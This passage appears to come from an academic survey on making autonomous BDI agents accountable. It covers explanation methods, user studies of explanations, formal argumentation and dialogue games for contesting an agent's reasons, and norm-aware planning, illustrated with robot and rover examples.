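The method also omits the conditions of earlier actions because it assumes that a person who asks about one action found the earlier ones unsurprising. This suits a curious user better than an investigator. If an operator asks robot S1 why it waited at the obstacle instead of turning back, the explanation may omit the robot's earlier decision to take that road.

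Both methods work from a tree without times, which causes problems when an agent repeats itself. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes answers from what the agent executed and attaches a time to each factor. It works with Jason, a programming language based on AgentSpeak. In its example, a cleaning robot checks one location after another and has to explain why it picked up garbage at time 2. The answer is that there was no garbage at time 1, so the robot carried on checking, and there was garbage at time 2, so it switched to the plan for removing it. Without the times, the answer would be that there both was and wasn't garbage.

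*AgentSpeaX* also gives agents two new types of message. An AskWhy message specifies an action, a time and optionally an alternative. The agent that sends it suspends the task that prompted the question until it receives the reasons in a TellWhy message. A software account-taker could use these messages to question another agent, but it would still need a norm that obliges the other agent to reply by a deadline. The system is a prototype. Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's trace into the explainer's format by hand, and they have not tested the explanations on people. The explainer's answers may also be incomplete, because it leaves out what an action requires if the program doesn't state it.

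### Finding where two accounts diverge

A person who finds an agent's conduct puzzling must have expected something else. If both reason correctly, they must differ over some fact or plan. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, treat explanation as a search for that difference. The agent has its trace, and the person's trace is their view of what the agent perceived, believed and should have done. The agent and the person reveal their traces to each other piece by piece until they find a divergence or establish that they agree.

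The worked example is a rover that has to drive to a waypoint, then to a second location, and drill there for a sample. Its program has four plans. The conditions stand before the arrow, + adds a belief, − removes one, and "do" marks a physical action:

```
1.  take_sample_message
      →  −take_sample_message, +goal_at_location

2.  safe_terrain, at_start, goal_at_location
      →  +at_waypoint, −at_start, do(move1)

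3.  safe_terrain, at_waypoint, goal_at_location
      →  +at_location, −at_waypoint, −goal_at_location,
         +goal_take_sample, do(move2)

4.  at_location, goal_take_sample
      →  −goal_take_sample, do(drill)
```

When the conditions of more than one plan hold, the rover selects the plan with the highest priority.

This time the rover reaches the waypoint and stops. The person expected it to drive on at time 17 and asks why it did not perform move2. The rover replies by asking why it should have. The person says that the rover should have selected plan 3 at time 16, and the rover asks why that plan. The person now has to support each of the plan's three conditions, and the rover checks each one against its own trace:

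| Condition of plan 3 | Person's trace | Rover's trace |
|---|---|---|
| The rover is at the waypoint | True from 14 to 16 | Same |
| It has the goal of reaching the location | True from 11 to 16 | Same |
| The terrain is safe | True from 6 to 16 | False from 15 to 16 |

The rover accepts the first two conditions and disputes the third. When asked why it thought the terrain was unsafe, it replies that it perceived the change at time 15. A perception comes from outside the program, so the program contains no further reason for it, and the dialogue ends after twelve moves.

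If the agent responds by asking what the person expected it to do, the two can discuss an omission, which a log of actions would not show. The person's expectation supplies the missing plan, and they can then examine its conditions one by one.

Questions about actions the agent did take follow the same path downwards. The agent explains an action by citing the plan that produced it, and explains the plan by citing the beliefs that met its conditions. Each belief came either from a perception, which ends that line of questioning, or from an earlier plan, which the person can question in turn.

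To keep track of all this, each participant maintains three records. M is its own trace, O is what the other party has asserted so far, and Ō is what the other party has denied. O and Ō start empty. Writing B_M[T] for the beliefs in record M at time T, and likewise for the other two, a participant has found a disagreement about beliefs when either of these holds:

```
B_O[T] ⊈ B_M[T]         the other party asserted a belief that M lacks
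B_Ō[T] ∩ B_M[T] ≠ ∅     the other party denied a belief that M contains
```

In the example, the rover's O comes to include the belief in safe terrain at time 15, which is missing from its M. The person's Ō comes to include the same belief, which is in the person's M. The rover and the person can therefore both identify this belief as the point on which they disagree. Similar tests reveal disagreements about perceptions, actions, the plan selected, and which plans exist or take priority.

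### What the dialogue guarantees

Dennis and Oren's longer article of the same name (2022) proves several properties of these dialogues:

- *Accuracy*: if a participant's record of the other party is correct before a move, it is still correct afterwards.
- *No dead ends*: whenever a move needs a response, at least one legal response exists.
- *Termination*: with a finite set of plans and conditions, every dialogue ends. A response either closes a line of questioning or eventually leads to an earlier time, and no question can go back beyond time 0.
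- *Length*: the number of moves grows at worst in proportion to g × T × k, where g is the number of conditions in a plan, T the number of time steps and k the number of plans. For the rover this product is 3 × 17 × 4 = 204.
- *Detection*: if the two traces contain different actions at some time, there is a dialogue that reaches the root cause, which is a plan one party doesn't know, a difference in priority, or a perception. If the traces are identical, no dialogue will report a disagreement.

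The detection result shows only that a suitable dialogue exists. Participants who follow the basic rules can still spend many turns on points they already agree on, and Dennis and Oren generated a large number of dialogues and chose examples to print that made intuitive sense. They therefore add a strategy in which a participant asks "why?" whenever it can, but only about things that conflict with its own trace. They prove that this restriction creates no dead ends.

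The guarantee also leaves open which party will learn the cause. In another example, a robot inspects a storage site for nuclear waste. Its program gives equal priority to inspecting the walls and the barrels, and it inspects the barrels. The person, who thinks the walls take priority, asks why it didn't inspect them. The dialogue ends when the person states this belief. The robot now knows where the misunderstanding lies, but the rules contain no move for telling the person. Dennis and Oren say this would be easy to add. It is the most important move for an account-taker, who otherwise leaves without an answer to their question.

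### What it leaves out

In both examples, a second program takes the person's role. The proofs assume that each side reasons perfectly from its own trace, but real people forget conditions and misapply rules. Dennis and Oren expect the dialogues to help people understand agents, but they have not tested this. Adapting the method to richer BDI languages would also take work, because the language in the proofs has no separate goals and allows only one action per plan. Other programs can be rewritten to fit, but the dialogue would then be about the rewritten plans, which the user may not recognise.

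The method doesn't include belief revision, so neither party changes its mind during the dialogue. A person who learns that the terrain was unsafe has to update their own view afterwards, and Dennis and Oren don't specify how. One dialogue may also reveal only one disagreement, so two people with several misunderstandings would have to update their views and start a new dialogue each time.

A more serious limit for accountability is that finding a disagreement doesn't settle who is right. If the rover's terrain sensor were faulty, the dialogue would still end with the rover reporting what it perceived, and the person would have no move for challenging the sensor. Challenging it would take something like formal argumentation, a logic for weighing conflicting reasons, which Dennis and Oren leave for later work.

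The person also cannot object to a plan that both sides know about and agree was correctly applied. In the earthquake scenario, the operator and S1 could agree on the age of the map and on the 24-hour threshold, and the dialogue would end there. The operator's useful conclusion, that 24 hours is too long after an earthquake, is a criticism of the norm, which the operator cannot raise in the dialogue.

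### Questions about rules

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that a person can ask about its norms directly, in ordinary English. The robot shops in a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its user has told it to bring home everything but has given it enough money for only one item. It also has a higher-priority norm against leaving with anything it hasn't bought.

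The robot comes back without the watch. When the user asks why it didn't leave with everything, the robot constructs the best course of action in which it does, and compares the norms each course would break. It replies that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important rules. If the user asks for details, the robot explains that it would have picked up both items, paid for the watch and left without paying for the glasses.

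This answer is closer to a justification than anything the rover says, because it explains why the conduct was better than the alternative. But if the user asks why the alternative would have been worse, the robot says that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. This only restates the ranking in its program and doesn't explain why the norm against stealing ranks higher.

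The user can also change the norms during the conversation. "You must not leave the store" adds a prohibition, and "you may leave the store" removes it. Starting the sentence with "suppose" makes the change hypothetical. When asked to suppose that it didn't have to bring everything, the robot reports that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules. The user can then make the change real. An account-taker could use this to test a remedy before ordering it, for example by asking what S1 would have done under a one-hour threshold.

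Two features would cause trouble in a real inquiry. After the user adds the rule against leaving the store, the robot lists its earlier departure as a violation. A fair account must apply the norms in force when the agent acted. Otherwise, conduct that complied at the time could count as a breach once a stricter norm is added. New norms also take priority over old ones, so a new instruction to bring home the watch could outrank the norm against stealing. Kasenberg and colleagues recognise the danger from malicious users and suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove norms, and that some moral norms should perhaps be permanent.

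The range of possible sentences is small. A norm can only require that some simple combination of facts always, never or eventually holds. To remove a norm, the user has to state it exactly. The paper demonstrates the system with sample conversations and reports no trial with users.

### Which explanations people prefer

Winikoff and colleagues gave the coffee example to 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about the three sources of coffee and was told which one Jo had used, which differed across three groups. Everyone then ranked five explanations from most to least preferred.

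People preferred two kinds of explanation to the rest. One combined a valuing with beliefs, for example that this was the best coffee available and that Jo had no money. The other gave only a specific valuing, for example that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. In two of the three groups, people preferred the valuing with beliefs to the specific valuing alone. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or the goal and the beliefs that made the action possible, did worse. A vague valuing, which said only that this was the best coffee available, came last except in the group where Jo had gone to the shop and the claim was plainly true.

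In the next survey, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine that they usually walk or cycle home, and that a phone assistant called SAM has just bought them a bus ticket without asking. Participants came from university lectures, student mailing lists and social media. They rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible five explanations were, and then ranked them. In this survey, a link was a statement that SAM needed to buy the ticket so that the person could take the bus.

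| What the explanation contained | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and a valuing | Most preferred |
| Beliefs, a valuing, a desire and a link | Middle |
| A valuing only | Middle |
| Beliefs only | Least preferred |
| Beliefs and a desire | Least preferred |

Including a valuing in an explanation raised the odds that people would prefer it by 1,002%, or about elevenfold. Beliefs raised the odds by 127% and desires by 72%, while a link lowered them by 69%. The figure for links is hard to interpret because only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have disliked its length instead.

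Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that earlier systems were wrong to limit explanations to a single belief or desire. The ranking supports them, since the favourite explanation gave two kinds of reason. But content seems to have mattered more than length. An explanation that gave only a valuing did as well as the one with all four elements, and better than the one that combined beliefs and a desire.

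These results may mean that people want a justification. The beliefs that there was no bicycle and that they had money explain what made the bus possible. The valuing explains why the bus was a good choice, since it was faster than walking and SAM believed that speed mattered most to them. It also lets them correct SAM if it is wrong about their priorities.

Many agents can't explain their choices in terms of preferences. Jason normally runs the first plan in the programmer's list whose conditions hold. The programmer may have had a good reason for that order, but the agent has no record of it, so the *AgentSpeaX* explainer can report a valuing only if someone has supplied the preferences separately.

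### When explanations lower confidence

Winikoff's 2026 study also tested whether people are better off with an explanation than without one. He recruited participants on the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned them full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Of 161 responses, he removed 30 for failing attention checks and 27 because two measures of the same person's trust disagreed too much, which left 104.

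People who received contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those who received full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale (p = 0.009 for the pancake robot and 0.042 for the drone), but they did not rate the explanations as better. When Winikoff later showed everyone both kinds side by side, people preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, the full version in two, and neither clearly in the other two. They reported a better understanding of the machine in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041), which is weak evidence given six comparisons.

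In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one covered only why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had not expected a toss and wanted to know something else. He recommends letting the person name the alternative, as the rover's questioner does by asking about move2.

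Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. He cites a similar result from Kaptein and colleagues, whose participants were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when it explained them.

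However, accountability processes start from a failure, and the machines in this study had not failed anyone. *When Robots Say No* (2025) uses a firefighting game in which a robot teammate lets the player down by declining to help immediately. An explanation from the robot reduced the damage to trust over time, compared with an unexplained refusal. The experiment ended too soon to show whether trust would have recovered anyway as the robot went on cooperating. Players also had to use the robot for some of the fires, which limited how far they could show distrust by avoiding it. Even so, their position is closer to that of the operator waiting for S1's late delivery than to that of someone reading about a successful pancake.

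### Whether people understood the agent correctly

Someone can like an explanation, trust the machine and feel well informed while being wrong about why the machine acted. The surveys would not detect this. In the coffee and bus surveys, people compared explanations of invented events, and an appealing but false explanation could have ranked as highly as a true one. In the 2026 survey, people reported how well they thought they understood the machine, but were not tested on it. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) also relies on participants' own ratings. After each trial, they rated their trust in the robot on 14 questionnaire items and the quality of its explanations on seven more, including how well they felt they understood its movements.

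The trust scores also can't show whether contrastive explanations helped people to judge the machines or simply made them more trusting. An account-taker should trust a sound agent more after hearing its explanation and a faulty agent less, but Winikoff describes the systems in his scenarios as trustworthy, so higher trust counted as success. For the same reason, it isn't clear that the full explanations did harm by lowering confidence. They may have given people more to doubt, which would be useful if the machine had been wrong.

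Researchers could test whether people understand an explanation by asking them to apply it. For example, once an operator has heard why S1 didn't request a mapping flight, researchers could ask whether the norm would allow a request with a 30-hour-old map and a mission priority of 4. Someone who has understood both conditions will say no. Researchers could also plant a fault in the agent's plans and see whether people can find it from the agent's explanations. The Whyline experiment came close to this, since it measured how quickly programmers fixed bugs rather than how they felt about the tool.

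Winikoff also cites an experiment on self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss, which is something an account-taker has to do. If that holds for other kinds of agent, a test of general understanding could miss the main benefit of an explanation to an account-taker.

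## How can a person dispute an agent's reasons?

An operator can understand why robot S1 didn't request a mapping flight and still think it should have. S1 may have believed something false about the road, chosen a poor plan, or followed a norm that made no sense after an earthquake. If the operator can only ask questions, S1 will explain its decision in more detail without answering the objection. Cranefield and colleagues therefore argued that one-off queries cannot provide full accountability, and required agents to be able to argue as well.

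The person questioning Dennis and Oren's rover could not challenge its sensor. To handle such a challenge, a program needs a way to compare conflicting reasons and determine which to accept.

### Which arguments survive

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published such a method, called abstract argumentation, in 1995. It uses only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, without considering their content. One argument attacks another when, for instance, its conclusion contradicts something the other relies on.

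Suppose that the operator and S1 have put forward four arguments about the map:

- A (operator): S1 should have requested a mapping flight, because its mission was urgent and it was free to ask for one.
- B (S1): S1 was not free to ask, because the norm requires a map at least a day old and S1's map was two hours old.
- C (operator): The norm should not apply here, because aftershocks had shifted the ground since the drones made the map.
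- D (S1): There had been no aftershocks, because the ground sensors recorded none.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks every one of that argument's attackers. An argument with no attackers needs no defence. The grounded extension is the most cautious set of arguments that a neutral judge could accept. To find it, the program starts with an empty set, works out which arguments the set defends, and repeats this with the result until nothing changes:

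```
F(X) = the arguments that X defends

F({})      = {D}        D has no attackers
F({D})     = {B, D}     D attacks C, the only attacker of B
F({B, D})  = {B, D}     no change, so stop
```

S1 wins, because D defeats C, which leaves B standing, and B defeats A. But suppose that the operator then discovers that the sensor nearest the road had no power that morning. This is a new argument, E, which attacks D:

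```
F({})         = {E}
F({E})        = {C, E}
F({C, E})     = {A, C, E}
F({A, C, E})  = {A, C, E}
```

One fact about a sensor has reversed the result.

Even so, A's success does not show that S1 was at fault. S1 obeyed its norm, and C shows only that the norm was unsuitable. If the operator wants to sanction S1, they must test the claim that S1 broke a norm, which C does not support. In the original scenario, the operator kept the two issues separate by changing the threshold and penalising nobody.

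Some disputes end in stalemate. If the operator says there was an aftershock and S1 says there wasn't, and neither gives a further argument, their arguments attack each other and the grounded extension contains neither. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes later versions of the theory that use preferences to break such ties. An attack fails if the argument it targets is strictly preferred to the attacking one, perhaps because it comes from a more reliable source, rests on a more recent law or serves a more important value.

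The calculation covers only the arguments that someone has made. If the operator had not checked the sensor, D would have stood and S1 would have won on a false premise. An agent that can search its whole trace in a second will often find more arguments than a tired person can, so it may win when it is wrong. The method doesn't prevent this, but it shows the operator which argument the result depends on, and therefore what to check.

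### Questions that attack an account

Dung's theory doesn't help anyone to think of an objection. For that, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon developed an argument scheme for practical reasoning, which is a template for arguments about what to do. S1 could use it to justify its decision like this:

```
In circumstances R     C3 needs the direct route; the map is two hours old
do action A            take the other route at once
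to bring about S       S1 is in the zone an hour late
achieving goal G       the wounded have their supplies
and promoting value V  their survival
```

The scheme has seventeen critical questions, which the table groups by the part of the argument they challenge. *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion*, by Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, defines most of them formally so that a program can check when each one applies.

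| Part of the account | Critical questions | What the operator could ask S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Are they true? Are they possible? | Did the map still match the ground? |
| Action | Is it possible? | Was the other route wide enough for you? |
| Consequences | Does the action have them? Are they possible? | Would the detour really add only an hour? |
| Goal | Do the consequences achieve it? Can anything achieve it? | Did you carry enough for everyone in the zone? |
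| Value | Does the goal promote it? Is it a legitimate value? | Would those supplies have kept people alive? |
| Choice of action | Could another action bring about the same consequences, goal or value? Does this one rule out an action that would promote another value? | Why not request a mapping flight first? |
| Side effects | Does the action harm the same value? Does it harm or promote another? | What work would stop if you needed help? |
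| Other agents | Will they do their part? | Was a debris robot sure to be free? |

The operator can use these questions to dispute S1's beliefs and its plan, but the scheme has no separate place for a norm. A designer might represent a forbidden action by leaving it off the agent's list of possible actions. In Riley and colleagues' program, S1 could then reject any suggested mapping flight as impossible, and that reply would defeat every argument it attacks, whatever values are at stake. The operator's best objection, that the threshold was too long, would fail automatically. To keep norms open to challenge, a designer has to state them as premises, as in argument B.

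The program can produce odd results, as its demonstration shows. Three agents, representing a student union, a lecturers' union and a government, discuss how to keep education spending on budget. The lecturers' agent asserts that nothing can achieve this, which defeats every argument that depends on that goal. The program still recommends higher tuition fees, because one surviving argument is that fees promote national economic security. That argument does not include the claim that fees would keep spending on budget.

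Riley and colleagues also warn that one carefully chosen question can sometimes defeat every argument and leave no recommendation, and that the agent asking it may be misinformed. They suggest that agents first agree on how to describe the problem, then settle the facts, and only then argue about what to do. So far they have evaluated the program only on example scenarios.

Preparing such a system for real use takes a lot of work. Modgil describes a program that helps clinicians argue about which patient should receive a donated organ. General-purpose schemes often gave people too little guidance in writing arguments, so the developers had to write versions specific to medical actions and their safety. Few organisations would do this to settle a dispute about one late parcel, but it makes more sense for a fleet of robots under the same norms, where the same objections will keep coming up.

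### Rules for conducting the dispute

Two parties also need rules about who may say what, and when. A dialogue game sets these rules by specifying the permitted moves, when they can be made, what effects they have and how the dialogue ends. The game in Riley and colleagues' program has only three moves: opening a dialogue, asserting something and closing the dialogue. The agents take turns, and the dialogue ends when all of them choose to close it in consecutive turns.

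Each agent has a commitment store, a public list of everything it has asserted. An account-taker can use this list to point out that S1 called its map reliable at one stage and doubtful at another. But in this program the list can only grow, so nobody can withdraw a statement. An operator who learns that C3 was carrying out an urgent rescue should be able to drop the complaint about the direct route.

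The games that Modgil describes also let participants question a claim, concede a point or retract one. Each move replies to an earlier one, so the dialogue forms a tree. A move is winning if it has no attacking replies or if all of them are losing. "Why?" counts as an attack because the other party must then give a reason. If the operator says that the ground had shifted and S1 asks why, the operator's claim is losing until they produce evidence.

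This rule could be unfair in an accountability dialogue, where the agent usually holds most of the evidence. The agent could answer every complaint with "why?" and win against anyone who has no access to its trace. An accountability protocol could instead require the agent to show that the ground had not changed, or at least to hand over whatever it recorded about it.

If both sides make every permitted argument they could build from the public statements, a claim wins the game exactly when Dung's theory would accept it. People overlook arguments, so in practice the game and the theory can differ. The result also leaves out anything an agent knows but has not said.

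### Why an accountability dialogue changes type

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by how they begin and what they are for. Five of their types could all occur in one conversation between the operator and S1:

- *Information-seeking*: one party wants information that the other probably has. Which route did you take?
- *Inquiry*: neither party knows the answer, and they look for it together. Had the ground shifted?
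- *Persuasion*: the parties disagree and try to convince each other. Was a one-day threshold reasonable?
- *Deliberation*: they have to decide what to do. What should the threshold be now?
- *Negotiation*: their interests conflict and they look for a deal. Which robot gives up its time to make the late delivery?

In *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney define these types more precisely and propose PARMA, a protocol for persuasion about actions. However, an accountability dialogue can't keep to one type, because each answer may raise a new disagreement or a question that nobody knows the answer to. Cranefield and Oren expect the debating phase to mix inquiry, information-seeking and persuasion, and they want it to include "what if" questions about what would have happened under a different norm or plan. They leave the protocol and the participants'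 strategies as open problems.

The participants need to know which type of dialogue they are in, because a good reply in one can be a bad reply in another. "Why didn't you request a flight?" may be a request for information or an accusation. If S1 treats a request for information as an accusation, it may select only the facts that favour it.

Riley and colleagues place inquiries inside a persuasion dialogue. Before the agents argue about actions, they pool their evidence about the facts, and all of them accept the outcome. If the evidence supports both a statement and its denial, the program assumes that the statement is true. Riley and colleagues say they chose this rule for lack of time. Under it, "there was an aftershock" would beat "there was no aftershock" just because of the wording. They advise choosing a rule to suit the application. In a safety-critical system, for instance, a single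 argument might be enough to establish that a danger exists.

### How people argue with machines

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) based the protocol in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* on 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled each part of the dialogues by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument, and derived the protocol from the sequences they found.

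In the explanation protocol by Madumal and colleagues, the explainer responds to a question by giving an explanation or asking for clarification. The questioner can accept the explanation, ask for more or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, in which the explainer can agree, counter or explain further. The conversation can then return to explaining, or the argument can stop at a counter-argument with both sides still disagreeing. An account-taker can still reach a judgment in that case, but would want a list of the points still in dispute. The protocol has no commitment stores that could provide this list, because Madumal and colleagues could not observe commitments in their data.

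In a test of the protocol, 14 people played a computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements and predicted where the opponent would build. A hidden researcher turned the predictions into chat messages, which the player could question or contradict. In one exchange, the player insisted that the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the researcher conceded the point.

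Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, a participant made a move before the previous exchange had finished. The rate is high partly because the hidden researcher followed the protocol when writing the agent's side. It also measures only the order of the moves, so a dialogue could fit perfectly even if the explanation was wrong and the player's objection had no effect.

There is least evidence about disputes with machines. People often argued with each other, except in the Reddit sessions, but Madumal and colleagues found little argument in the 85 dialogues between people and chatbots. Their rules for disputing a machine's explanation therefore come mostly from disputes between people. People may well argue more with current language models, which can follow an objection far better than the chatbots of that time.

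*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) describes a system in which people and software agents compete for space under shared rules. The system turns each rule into an argument and pairs it with a small function that checks whether the argument holds in the present case. Attacks between arguments show which rules take priority. In the simplest set of rules, the agent with the higher rank has right of way, but an agent with a task goes ahead of one without. If one agent claims right of way because of its rank, the other can reply that it has a task. If the first has no task, it cannot counter this and must give way.

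In the experiment, 35 students and staff each had to steer an officer across a crowded barracks with 50 units of fuel. Each move or wait used one unit, each collision used five, and every ten seconds used one more. Four of the eight other agents had right of way over the player. Players had the rules on paper. Eleven people played with two rules, twelve with four and twelve with nine. Everyone played one round with hints and one without. A hint gave the winning argument and one of the losing ones, so players could see why the claim had failed.

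Hints improved scores more for players with nine rules than for those with two (p = 0.0004) or four (p = 0.015). Hints also reduced collisions more in the nine-rule group. People with only two rules scored better without hints (p = 0.03). Afterwards, nine of the twelve people with nine rules said the hints were very useful and that they had mainly relied on them. Six of the eleven with two rules said the hints were not useful.

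The study shows that arguments can help people apply complicated rules, but no player disputed an argument. The software argued for both sides in the background, and players saw only the hint. The other agents never made mistakes, so we don't know from the study whether players would have noticed a bad hint. The system could produce one, because each function checks an argument only against what that agent knows. Raymond and colleagues point out that an argument can be "demonstrably true" in their sense and still be false. People with the most complicated rules would be the most likely to rely on a bad hint and would find the error hardest to spot.

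Players argued about an opponent's plans in one experiment and received advice about right of way in the other, so neither had people dispute an agent's own actions. An operator who challenges S1 after people are harmed has more at stake, and S1 or its owner has more reason to resist.

### Persuasion or joint inquiry

Most formal research on dialogue treats a dispute as persuasion, which one party wins and the other loses. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems should conduct inquiries instead. In an inquiry, two parties can build an argument together, each supplying premises that the other lacks. Each can also attack its own argument, since both want the right answer. In the paper's example, a travel assistant offers a holiday in Dubai or Miami and asks why the user prefers Miami.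 The user objects to labour practices in Dubai, and the assistant can take this into account in later suggestions.

Modgil had earlier supported a similar proposal with work by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who think that human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments. People reasoning alone tend to find support for what they already believe and to favour choices that are easy to justify. They reason better in groups, provided everyone wants to find the truth or the right decision.

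An accountability process can't assume that common interest. An agent that expects a sanction, or the company that owns it, may benefit from a one-sided defence. To guarantee that an inquiry will establish exactly the claims that the available beliefs justify, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues assume that participants are honest and put forward every argument the rules allow. They consider this reasonable when the aim is collaborative. The assumption suits a discussion about a better threshold for old maps, where the operator and S1 both gain from a good answer, but it is much less safe when they are deciding who was at fault. In that case, the protocol could require S1 to support each factual premise with an entry from a tamper-evident trace, so that the operator can check the evidence however well S1 argues.

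Language models could make these dialogues much easier to use by letting people object in their own words. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that a model could identify the scheme behind an argument, fill in unstated premises and choose critical questions, while separate components manage the dialogue and evaluate it under the protocol. In their preliminary investigations, models could identify schemes and explain their choices, though they confused similar schemes, as human annotators also do. They were worse at identifying which critical question an argument addressed. These results date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better.

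The separate evaluation matters for contestability, meaning that a person can challenge a particular reason and a successful challenge changes the conclusion. In an ordinary chat, a model might accept the correction that the sensor had no power and then repeat that S1 was right. It might also abandon a sound conclusion because the user sounded annoyed. If ordinary code computed the grounded extension, accepting argument E would remove D and restore A, however the model phrased its reply. But the model would still identify the arguments and which ones attacked which, so the operator would need to be able to dispute that step too, for example by objecting that the model had misread C as an accusation that S1 broke a rule.

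Some learned systems offer no reasons that a person could attack. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) proposes a way to dispute claims about how such a system behaves. In an information-seeking dialogue, one program questions another, which answers on the system's behalf. The paper's example is a film recommender whose policy requires independent action films by female directors to lead to recommendations from at least ten genres. Each answer becomes an argument that a particular input has a certain property. Two arguments attack each other if their inputs are similar but their properties differ.

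Because these attacks are always mutual, the grounded extension keeps only the arguments that have no attackers. A single contrary case is therefore enough to remove the claims about every input similar to it, whereas an average over all films could hide the problem. A critic with one good counterexample has a lot of influence, but whoever defines "similar" has even more. Aler Tubella and colleagues compare films by their keywords, and note that inputs could instead be sorted into classes, with members of the same class treated as similar. A company could rule out most counterexamples by choosing a narrow enough definition.

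## How should an agent adapt its reasoning to what people expect?

An accountable agent has to adapt its reasoning both when it chooses a plan it may later have to defend and when an inquiry finds fault with that reasoning. Showing an agent that its reasoning was faulty achieves little if it does the same thing next time. For example, an operator who shows that robot S1's map threshold was too long wants S1 to plan differently in future, and would have preferred it to foresee the problem before anyone suffered.

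### Weighing norms before acting

An expectation-aware agent, as Cranefield and colleagues define it, takes other people's expectations into account when it plans, including the prospect of questions and a sanction if it fails. Researchers have built part of this into BDI agents. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, add a step in which the agent simulates each plan whose conditions hold, counts the norms it would fulfil and violate, and gives it a score:

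```
utility  =  base utility
            + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight)
            − (norms violated × violation weight)
```

The base utility is the worth of achieving the goal itself.

In their example, an agent has to clear people from a flooded area, area 1. Its plan is to close the area, move everyone to another area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids moving people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from nearby, meaning areas 2 to 4. There are six ways to fill in the plan. With both weights at 1 and no base utility, they score as follows:

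| People go to | Services come from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to use nearby services | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

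The agent moves people to area 3 and calls the services from area 4. It needs the simulation because area 2 becomes unsafe only once area 1 is closed. If it checked the norms against only its current beliefs, it would miss the violation.

If area 4 had no emergency services to send, the agent would be indifferent between moving people into danger and calling services from slightly too far away, because both options score 0. Most people would not be indifferent, so a designer would need to give each norm its own weight. The simulation also assumes that every action succeeds, so the agent can't distinguish a reliable plan from a risky one.

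This method ranks plans but can't add a step to make a plan comply with a norm. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, make this possible by turning each norm into a small goal with three plans: comply, violate, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. Their agent has to get to work, and can walk, share a ride, drive or take the train, which requires a ticket. A ticket costs 1 and driving costs 2. Travelling without a ticket costs 1.5, an estimate that combines the fine with the chance of getting caught.

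Suppose the agent values sustainable travel enough to treat the train as no slower than the car, so that only cost matters. If it also values spending on public services, it might halve the cost of a ticket from 1 to 0.5, and would then buy one. If it instead doubles the cost to 2, it travels without a ticket because the likely fine costs less. If driving becomes cheaper than both the ticket and the fine, it drives. An agent unaware of the norm would treat the train as free and take it.

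The agent travelling without a ticket knows that others expect it to buy one, but has calculated that the expected fine is lower than the fare. If an inspector questioned it, it could give the truthful and useful answer that the expected fine is too low. But its calculation includes only the consequences that someone has entered. To reflect accountability fully, it would also have to include the burden of answering questions and the consequences of failing to meet expectations that aren't set out in any rule.

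### Why good enough is the standard

An agent that plans with an inquiry in mind should aim for an acceptable result, because the account-taker will judge it by that standard.

Cranefield and Oren call this approach satisficing. The taxi driver only had to keep within the estimate of 20 to 30 minutes, not be as fast as possible. Service contracts work the same way, since they usually specify a minimum level of performance. The standard also reflects the limited information and time people have for making decisions.

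An agent that aims for the best average result can still fail to do what people expect. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on 90% of trips and 50 minutes on the rest, while the ring road always takes 27. The motorway averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 minutes, so an agent that minimises average time will take it and exceed its 30-minute estimate on one trip in ten. An agent that is held accountable for journeys over 30 minutes will take the ring road.

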